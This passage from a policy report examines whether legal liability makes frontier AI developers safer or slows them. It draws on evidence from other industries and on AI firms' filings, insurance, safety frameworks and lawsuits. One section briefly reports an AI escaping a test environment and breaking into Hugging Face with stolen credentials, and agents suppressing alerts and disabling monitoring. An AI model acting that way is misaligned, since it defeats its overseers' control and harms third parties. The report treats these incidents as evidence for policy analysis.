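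Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault, and families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers similar no-fault compensation for harm from AI agents. Such a scheme pays victims quickly, but a flat tax doesn't reward a manufacturer for making a safer product.

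Amy Finkelstein (2004) found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policies raised the returns on existing vaccines. One was the 1986 act, but the other two increased demand by recommending or paying for vaccination, so the figure does not isolate the effect of liability. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the United States during the 1990s, after the act had removed most of the threat of lawsuits. Researchers had already been working on it when litigation peaked, so it is unclear from the timing whether liability hastened or delayed it.

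The small aircraft industry followed a similar course. According to Viscusi, suits followed 90% of crashes. American production of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994, although high fuel prices, recession and a large stock of used aircraft contributed. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna had stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and resumed production after the act passed.

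The 18-year limit also allowed economists to test whether liability had prevented crashes. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft just before and after they passed the limit. The chance of an accident fell once the manufacturer was no longer liable, and pilots and owners seemed to take more care. The comparison measures how owners reacted to losing the right to sue, but not how liability had affected the original design, because the aircraft were already about 18 years old.

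### Whether liability made products safer

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the research on small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had made them safer. Polinsky and Shavell argue that manufacturers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful, because they lose customers after accidents and have to follow regulators' rules. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky criticised this conclusion, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

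Viscusi is similarly doubtful. He compared American states that allow punitive damages with those that do not, and found no significant difference in chemical accidents, toxic releases or accidental deaths. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. That estimate is uncertain because states that limited liability may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for.

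Surveys of managers give more favourable results. In 1987, the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder International interviewed 101 senior executives of large American companies. More than half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and about 20% said they had decided against introducing new products. Managers may exaggerate either effect, but a national accident rate is also a poor measure of product design, because it depends on how people use products and includes many accidents that no design would have prevented. The device study measures individual products and finds an improvement, so liability probably improved some designs even if its effect on total accidents was too small to detect.

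Courts can also discourage the analysis that safety requires. Viscusi describes a case over a minivan door latch in which a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler. The company had compared the cost of a stronger latch, 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for retooling, with the expected benefit. The plaintiff's lawyers presented that comparison as proof that Chrysler was cold-blooded. In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished companies for such analysis even when the company had valued lives at the government's figure.

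A frontier developer that estimates its model's chance of causing a disaster creates similar evidence against itself. If it finds a 1% risk and releases the model, a jury may conclude that it knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Lawyers would find no such estimate at a rival that never made one. Unless courts treat the failure to test as negligence, liability could then cost the careful developer more and discourage it from measuring risk.

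Uncertainty can also count against a safer product. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. 57% of the judges chose the old drug, explaining that people blame companies less for well-known hazards. Every frontier model is a new product with uncertain risks, so this bias might delay safer models as well as dangerous ones.

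### From manufacturers to AI developers

The manufacturers in these studies differed from frontier AI developers in ways that affect almost every estimate. Most were solvent, and when one was not, as with Vitek, claimants sued its suppliers. An AI start-up facing a claim worth many times its assets may respond much less to liability than a large device maker would.

Their victims were usually also their customers, or patients whose doctors chose the product, so a suit could cost them sales as well as damages. In a study of 29 product liability suits, Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that even news of a pending suit lowered the defendant's share price. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces reinforce liability in this way for product accidents, but do little to discipline firms over catastrophes that hit people outside the market. If an AI system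 spreads a virus among people who never used it, its customers may keep paying for it. The developer would then lose only the damages, so it might respond less than device makers did to a claim of the same size. Liability would also be more necessary, because the risk of losing customers would do less to deter the developer from causing harm. Polinsky and Shavell treat harm to strangers separately from harm to buyers for this reason.

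Shifting liability from customers to producers can also have perverse results. Helland, Seabury and colleagues (2014) consider a national producer that shares liability for its product with local customers. If one state shifts liability to the producer, that state may be too small a market to make the producer change the product. Local customers, who now face less liability, may use more of it. The paper is about drug companies and doctors, but its argument also applies to a single state that makes AI developers liable and exempts the companies that deploy their models. The argument is weaker if damages in that state are large enough to influence the producer's national decisions.

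The greatest difference between these industries and AI is that AI developers are in a race. A device maker could delay launches for seven years, return to its usual pace within about two more and stay in business, but a frontier developer with rivals only a few months behind could lose its lead if it released no models for a year. Viscusi and Moore's curve also describes firms that could abandon one product and sell others. A developer that expects a prize of $1 trillion has a reason to continue where an ordinary manufacturer would withdraw, so its research spending may not start to fall until liability is much higher.

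The fall in device launches is the most relevant result for the claim that liability slows careful firms, because it shows a large delay at firms that were also doing more safety research. It supports the claim only in part, since those firms were not necessarily more careful than their rivals. Viscusi's evidence on risk analysis suggests why careful firms might suffer more from liability, but it comes from individual trials and mock juries rather than data on which firms fell behind.

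There is stronger evidence that liability redirects research. Safety patents rose during device litigation, and device patents fell when states reduced doctors' liability. An AI developer could respond similarly by assigning more researchers to safeguards. How much this would help depends on whether the developer also slowed down, since labs in Gan's model partly offset required safety spending by racing harder.

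## Where hazardous work goes when firms cannot pay

The device makers that Galasso and Luo studied could mostly pay what they owed. Many firms in other hazardous industries are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe. Some economists argue that liability then drives wealthier firms out of dangerous work and leaves it to firms with little to lose. In an AI race, reckless developers would replace solvent ones. Studies of chemical plants, toxic waste and oil wells test parts of this argument.

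### Whether liability moves work to small firms

Workers who handle a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying. For example, it can hand its most dangerous tasks to a separate small company, which may have closed or run out of money by the time the workers sue. They tested this idea using data on American industries from 1967 to 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They concluded that such spin-offs might be a significant problem.

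The pesticide Kepone is a well-known example. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted its production to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the pesticide back to it. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that Kepone dust covered the plant's floor and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it because the company was worth only $32.

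A rise in the number of small firms is weaker evidence than a case like this, because small firms enter growing industries for many reasons. The rise also does not show whether large firms gave up the work or whether the newcomers were less careful.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, American law increased the liability for oil spills. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies then carried more of their crude oil through American waters themselves, both in total and as a share of the oil shipped. The theory predicts the opposite, and many observers had expected the companies to hire small, nearly insolvent shipping firms.

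Brooks explains that a judgment-proof contractor takes too little care, which can increase the liability that still reaches the company hiring it. Suppose a spill would cost $1 billion, and an oil company's own ships have a 1% chance of causing one each year. Its expected liability is $10 million a year. A poor contractor has a 3% chance of a spill, and courts would make the oil company pay in half of those cases. Hiring the contractor would raise the company's expected liability to $15 million. The company gains from contracting out only if doing so protects it from more liability than the contractor's carelessness adds.

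Alberini and Austin used data on chemical spills to look for a shift towards small firms. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and most states have their own versions for less serious sites. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability under these state laws in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in chemical spills at industrial sites in each state and year from 1987 to 1995.

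Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved the number of injuries, after allowing for the fact that states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. Before that adjustment, states with strict liability had recorded more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Past spills helped to predict which states would adopt the rule, and they may also predict later injuries, so the method does not fully separate cause from effect. A simpler comparison among strict-liability states found that injuries fell by only about 10% over five years under the rule.

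Small and large plants had different effects under the two rules:

| Liability rule in the state | 1% more plants with fewer than 20 employees | 1% more plants with 20 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1.24% more injuries | No significant change |
| Negligence | No significant change | 1.73% more injuries |

In 1999, Alberini and Austin took this as support for the idea that large firms had moved risky work to small ones. But strict liability could also have made injuries depend more on the number of small plants without moving any work, by making large plants safer and leaving small ones unchanged. The data do not identify which plant caused each injury, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations. A plant with few workers may also belong to a rich company. The more cautious journal version, Alberini and Austin (2002), again finds that strict liability reduced releases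 overall and that small firms were associated with more releases in strict-liability states, but it does not conclude that small firms became more numerous.

In this report's terms, the selection effect may have worked against safety in these states, but the care effect appears to have been larger.

The evidence is clearer that hazardous property moves to poorer owners when a bill is about to come due. An oil or gas well that stops producing must be plugged to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater, and plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. Owners sold low-revenue wells more often than other wells, and the buyers of those low-revenue wells tended to be smaller than the sellers.

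*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that went from large firms to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept. Some of these sales may have been efficient, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer, but that cannot easily explain why small firms so often left wells unplugged after production had stopped. The study compares owners rather than liability rules, so it does not show how much more work would move if liability increased.

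### Less care behind a corporate shield

A company can also limit its liability without selling anything, by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. The subsidiary's creditors can normally take only what the subsidiary owns. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured the effect of strengthening this protection.

Before 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for toxic sites that an insolvent subsidiary left behind. In areas with about half of the country's plants, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Elsewhere, claimants generally had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. After that, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate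 form or had itself operated the polluting site.

The ruling changed the law in some regions and left it much the same in others, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent company, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003.

| Outcome at subsidiaries' plants | Change after the ruling, relative to plants where the law was already narrow |
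|---|---|
| Toxic waste released into the ground | Up 5–9% |
| Improvements to production processes that reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Chance of a high-risk credit score | Up about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3% |

Plants without a parent company did not pollute more, so a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution is an unlikely cause. The companies produced the same amount but put less effort into preventing pollution.

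The increase came from subsidiaries with poor records of paying bills on time. This fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was also about three times as large at plants whose parents were closer to financial distress, and it was concentrated in companies whose executives stood to gain most from a volatile share price. Akey and Appel warn that the companies compared also differed in other ways, so the explanations for these patterns are less certain than the overall increase.

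The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study with a much larger figure, in which each added layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Companies with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers, so the 39% does not estimate the effect of adding a layer. The 5–9% figure is a better guide to cause and effect because the court ruling came from outside the companies.

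That figure measures the effect of only one change in the law. The subsidiaries themselves remained liable, and other federal rules on toxic waste still applied to them. Removing all liability might have increased pollution by much more.

### Paying for the damage before drilling

Firms have often run out of money by the time they are fined. Alberini and Austin mention a Virginia landfill that owed $1.5 million in fines, filed for bankruptcy and paid $100,000. To avoid this problem in the oil and gas industry, Texas passed a law in 2001 that required producers to post a bond, under which an insurer or bank promises to pay if the producer does not clean up its wells. The bond's price depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

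Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the way Texas introduced the rule to measure its effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose to comply late. Many small producers left the industry instead of posting a bond. The table follows producers that were already active before 1997:

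| Producers, by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect | Left in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exits fell below their earlier level in the following year, perhaps because some producers that would soon have closed anyway had already left. In Boomhower's main estimates, the rule raised the exit rate for all producers by 5 to 7 percentage points. A comparison with Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule, gives 7.5 points. With about 6,700 active producers a year, these estimates imply 350 to 500 extra exits.

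*TAEP's Mills trying to bring stability to Texas independents*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports a larger figure from the head of a trade group, who said that Texas had 1,894 fewer operators in February 2003 than in January 2002. That count does not separate departures caused by the bond from ordinary closures.

The remaining small producers cut output by about 5%. Others transferred their drilling leases. The smallest 60% of producers transferred 15.6% of their leases in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

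The environmental results were large:

- Producers that left the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month in total, down from about 16.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% in Texas alone and by 51% after a comparison with Louisiana.

The fall in abandoned wells is the most convincing of these results, because it began when producers started to leave with bonds in place. Boomhower dates the other two improvements from June 2001, when the law had passed but nobody had to comply yet. Producers may have improved their records early to get a cheaper bond. The blowout figures also cover the whole state, so they do not show which producers became safer. Boomhower found that the other rules Texas changed in those two years were mainly procedural, so they are an unlikely explanation.

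Violations fell partly because small producers became more careful and partly because those with the worst records left. Both changes reduced risk, whereas the opposite happens in the race models when a rule restrains only those who can pay.

Some useful producers may have left too. Supporters of a 2003 bill complained that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization's analysis of the bill. Boomhower found that most of the lost output was high-cost production whose social cost may have exceeded its benefit, but a small producer with a clean record could still have closed because an insurer charged too much.

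### Small firms and frontier AI labs

Small firms could take over hazardous work in these industries because the work can be divided into small jobs. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. Training a frontier AI model costs billions of dollars, so a company of that size cannot take the lead, even if it has little fear of lawsuits. The entry of small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins studied is therefore a poor model of a race between frontier developers.

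It better describes the companies that use frontier systems. A developer worried about suits over an automated chemistry laboratory could license its model to a small company to run the laboratory, much as Allied did with Kepone. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would stay liable for catastrophic harm whoever deployed the model, but it might still escape liability for smaller harms.

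The cost of training keeps out poor entrants, but it does not guarantee that a developer can pay damages. A lab that raises $20 billion and spends $18 billion on computing power has $2 billion left to compensate victims of an accident, plus whatever it could get by selling its model. If the accident makes the model unsellable, the lab may be judgment-proof.

A company may be able to reduce its expected liability by doing hazardous work through a subsidiary. In the earlier example, skipping three weeks of tests was worth $1 billion to a company but added $1.5 billion to its expected liability if it could pay for a $300 billion disaster in full. If only a subsidiary with $5 billion of assets had to pay, the added liability would be $25 million, and the group would skip the tests even though its total wealth had not changed.

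This arrangement would be harder for an AI company to use than for a chemical company. If the subsidiary owned the winning model, it would also own most of the prize, and claimants could take it. To protect the prize, the parent would have to keep the model and leave only the dangerous operations in the subsidiary. But a parent that trained the model could be sued as its developer. Under *Bestfoods*, parents remain liable for sites they operate themselves. The case concerned only one environmental law, but a court might reason similarly about a parent whose staff trained and ran an AI system.

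A shielded AI lab could also do more harm than the factories did. Factories that took less care saved money but produced no more than before, whereas an AI lab that skips tests saves time and gains on its rivals, so even a modest fall in care could change who wins. AI developers also face fewer safety regulations than factories that handle toxic waste, so there is less to restrain them if liability weakens.

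Akey and Appel's results for companies near financial distress suggest how a heavily indebted lab might behave. Such a lab needs money for its next debt payment more than protection from a lawsuit that may never come. The comparison fits best with a lab that has spent most of its funding and must release a stronger model to attract new investors. That lab has more reason to hurry than a distressed chemical company, whose survival did not depend on installing a better factory filter.

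A rule like the one Texas applied to drillers might remove a lab that cannot pay for its accidents from the race, or force it to find a backer with enough money to pay. It would affect the leading labs much less. Violations by large drillers did not change noticeably after the Texas law passed, because those companies could already pay for their damage. A frontier developer that can pay for most accidents would likewise have little new reason to slow down.

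Texas also had an advantage over any government that tries to regulate AI in this way. Oil wells cannot move, and operating one requires a state licence, so a producer that refused to post a bond had to stop or sell. None of these studies includes a firm that could avoid the rule and keep competing, as a foreign AI lab might.

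## What AI developers have done under the threat of suit

Several frontier AI developers now face lawsuits and government investigations. Their filings, safety policies and lobbying provide evidence of how much liability matters to them, and this evidence is more direct than that from oil wells and chemical plants.

### What companies tell investors

A company that offers shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing what could hurt the investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares it with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The table also draws on other accounts of the two filings and on SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version from June 2026.

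| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on risk | 93 of 335 | 38 of more than 250 |
| Money for legal claims | $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz | $530 million reserve for litigation of all kinds |
| Insurance | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Company uses its own funds for losses and liabilities from cyberattacks |
| Competition in AI | Delaying or withholding a model may weaken its position | Some rivals have more money, and competition may cut prices |

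The number of pages about a risk is weak evidence of how much that risk affects a company's decisions. Describing a danger costs the company almost nothing and helps protect it from investors who might later claim that it hid the danger. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate.

The sums are more informative but cover only some kinds of liability. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that part of SpaceX's reserve could go to claims over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. American accounting rules require a reserve only when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. A 1% chance of having to pay for a $1 trillion disaster therefore adds nothing to the reserve, even though the expected loss is $10 billion.

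EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a severe incident could expose it to liability, but that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. The company also expects to suffer if a rival causes the accident, because the public and regulators might turn against the whole industry. A loss shared across the industry gives a developer less reason to be careful than liability that falls only on the responsible company.

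A developer can also lose customers by showing restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company considers the losses AI could cause its shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. Liability is supposed to correct this externality. Chakravorti also notes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Viscusi's mock jurors similarly punished companies for analysing risks.

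SpaceX told investors that some of Grok's features could lead to lawsuits, but it was still offering them. MLex quotes the company's warning that the "Spicy" mode, which has looser content filters, might increase the risk of litigation and enforcement.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Many insurers want to stop covering AI risks. AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure* lists Great American and W. R. Berkley among the companies that asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. The insurance broker Aon estimates that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not thousands of simultaneous losses.

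State commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to an April report in The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the think tank CSIS. CSIS argues that most businesses effectively cannot carry out activities they are unable to insure.

That argument applies better to companies that use AI than to those that build it. Anthropic went public even though it had warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A developer that can pay for an accident should be more careful without insurance, because it bears the whole loss itself.

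Insurance exclusions may also shift liability from customers to developers. A hospital whose policy no longer covers AI errors may ask its supplier for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it if somebody sues. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed that some of its indemnities have no cap. A start-up with few assets could make the same promise but might be unable to keep it.

*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI discussed covering its own risks through a captive, an insurance company that it would own. OpenAI said it had insurance and did not currently have a captive. A captive holds its owner's money, so it would add little to the total that victims could collect.

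Insurers may return to the market. Semafor compares AI with cyberattacks in the 2010s, when insurers had little past data and suffered large losses. They raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and developed better models of the risk, and most stayed in the business.

### Clauses that let developers relax their safeguards

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some frameworks allow a developer to do less if its rivals do less.

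| Framework | Version | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Version 2, February 2025 | Make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 2, October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection |
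| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3, February 2026 | Keep developing in some cases where it would once have had to pause, because it now separates its own commitments from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt |

To make a change under its clause, OpenAI must announce it, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed the last condition, the most reckless company's safeguards would still be the reference point for the others, but the others would keep theirs stronger.

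Anthropic has taken a similar position on slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does.

The reasoning resembles Tan's cancellation effect. If a rival has already created a danger, a second unsafe system may add little to it. Strict liability would weaken this reasoning, because a developer would pay for the harm its own system caused even if a rival's system was just as dangerous.

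A developer sued for negligence might argue that it had taken the industry's usual precautions, but American courts do not always accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for lacking working radios, although most tugboat companies did not supply them. An AI developer that publicly announced weaker safeguards would also give claimants a record of what it knew.

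These clauses show that developers expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not how often developers would invoke the clauses or whether the threat of a lawsuit would stop them from doing so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

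| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and California's attorney general later began an investigation |
| Early October | OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| Early November | OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise |
| Mid-November | OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models |
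| November 16 | California sued OpenAI |

OpenAI told Boone that since the break-in it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

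A public nuisance claim lets a state act against a continuing danger without waiting for a catastrophe. California used the same theory against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Applying the theory to AI model testing is new.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Taking profits could affect a race differently from compensation, because compensation depends on the harm, which may have been modest at Hugging Face, while a payment based on profits grows with what the developer gained by taking the risk. If skipping a safety step gained a developer $1 billion and courts took back that gain half the time, skipping it would be worth only $500 million on average. However, it may be hard to trace any profit to what went wrong, because the agents were taking a test, not serving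 customers.

### What one case can show

California sued after OpenAI had made the changes it listed, so the suit itself cannot have caused them. The earlier investigation may have contributed, but OpenAI also had to reassure customers and the government, and it had its own reason to stop agents from escaping its test environments.

Comparing OpenAI with other developers would help separate these motives. OpenAI said California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If labs that faced no investigation strengthened their safeguards in the same way, the legal threat probably mattered little, but if only OpenAI did, the threat or the public embarrassment is a more likely explanation.

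OpenAI released GPT-6.2 after four months of legal exposure, so the exposure did not stop it from launching new frontier models. The exposure may have delayed them, but nobody outside the company knows when OpenAI would otherwise have released them.

The case also provides some evidence about how the threat of suit affects openness. Bonta used OpenAI's October report and November research against the company, which is the danger Anthropic described to its investors. OpenAI published both while the state was investigating, so the threat did not completely stop it from publishing, though it is unknown whether it withheld anything else.

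A court order could also affect who leads the race. If OpenAI had an even chance of beating one rival, and the order delayed it by three months, its chance would fall to about 44% under Gan's odds. This would make the race more dangerous only if the rival was more reckless than OpenAI, and we can't tell from OpenAI's incident which developer is the most careful.

### Suits over chatbots and minors

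Developers have made clearer changes after suits involving children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Two more families sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. The company announced parental controls a week later and introduced them in late September.

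The timing suggests these suits mattered, but both companies were under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its age limit.

The precautions were also unlikely to affect the race for stronger models. OpenAI could add parental controls without delaying its next model, and Character.AI had largely stopped training its own large models by the time of the first suit. The cases therefore fit the prediction that liability works best at encouraging precautions that take little time and prevent harm to identifiable victims.

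The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 2024 to beat Google, cutting months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI denies that it was responsible for Raine's death. If the allegation about testing is true, the possibility of such suits did not stop OpenAI from cutting its safety testing to compete.

Governments can act faster than courts award damages. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexualised images, and California opened an investigation. Within days, xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit photographs of real people. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters later reported that SpaceX had warned that inquiries into such images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". These events support the earlier argument that exclusion from a market can be a stronger threat than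 a judgment, at least for a feature that a company can change quickly.

### Who lobbied for what

Developers have not all taken the same side on liability.

| Debate | Asked for less liability or opposed the bill | Asked for more liability or supported the bill |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version |
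| Federal AI policy, 2025 | Google argued that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse | |
| Illinois' SB 3444, 2026 | OpenAI supported this liability shield | Anthropic opposed the shield |
| Model state law, 2026 | | The Future of Life Institute proposed strict liability |

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop most of the penalties in SB 1047 that could apply before any harm occurred, and to rely instead on holding developers liable for catastrophes they caused. A developer that feared lawsuits more than regulation would probably not have proposed this.

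One explanation for the opposition is that liability threatens companies enough to change what they do. Anthropic's lawyers described the possible damages in Bartz as "potentially business-threatening". OpenAI supported the Illinois shield even though the shield required developers to publish a safety plan, so it must have valued the protection more than it minded the extra burden. That burden was probably small, though, because California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks.

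The other explanation is that companies resist any cost, whether or not it would change their decisions. This fits the broad opposition to SB 1047, which would also have imposed audits and other duties, but not Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield, which would have protected Anthropic too. However, Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and it gave up little by publicly opposing a bill that was unlikely to pass.

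Lobbying against liability does not show whether liability is large enough to slow developers, because lobbying is cheap compared with the prize. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on a campaign that raises the chance of a liability shield by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worthwhile if the shield would save more than $200 million. In the earlier example of a race for a $1 trillion prize, one month of delay cost $20 billion, a hundred times as much. A developer could therefore gain from fighting liability even if the expected cost of liability was far too small to make it wait.

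## Collecting a judgment from a developer that has won

Besides lobbying, a developer can avoid liability by failing to pay after it loses in court. In the earlier examples, claimants could take whatever a developer owned, but a developer that has won the race may own trillions of dollars that claimants cannot seize.

### From verdict to payment

Claimants who win a verdict must still collect the money. American federal courts normally give a defendant 30 days before claimants can start collecting, and the defendant can hold them off during an appeal by posting a bond that guarantees payment. If it posts no bond, claimants can question the company and others under oath about the company's assets. They can then ask for orders to seize its property, empty its bank accounts and redirect money that its customers owe. If the company resists, US marshals enforce the orders. The marshals belong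 to the executive branch, so courts depend on the government's willingness to use force.

A large AI lead could make each step harder. Claimants can easily find offices and bank accounts, but the leading developer's most valuable asset may be a model it has never released. Only the developer's staff would know what the model could do, and they could quickly copy its weights to another country.

A model's weights are also awkward to seize. They earn nothing without chips to run them, and the chips often belong to suppliers. If a court auctioned a model that had caused a disaster, it would pass the danger on to the buyer. Claimants might do better to leave the company running and take part of its revenue or some of its shares, as PG&E's victims did. But they would then need either the managers' cooperation or a government able to replace the managers.

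### A winner that is rich but ordinary

Courts can make even a very large company pay. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its smaller rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion for interfering with a takeover. Texas law required Texaco to post a bond for the full judgment while it appealed, and Texaco could not raise it. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and settled for $3 billion. Texas has since capped such bonds at $25 million, so a developer could keep nearly all its cash and continue to race while it appealed there.

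A richer defendant could spend more on escaping a judgment. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem with the windfall clause in 2020. The clause is a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version under which a company that earned $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion would owe $488 billion.

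In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. If the clause's supporters had spent $10 million on drafting it, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike doubts that any past case was much more lopsided than a thousand to one, so nobody knows whether the legal system would still work at that ratio.

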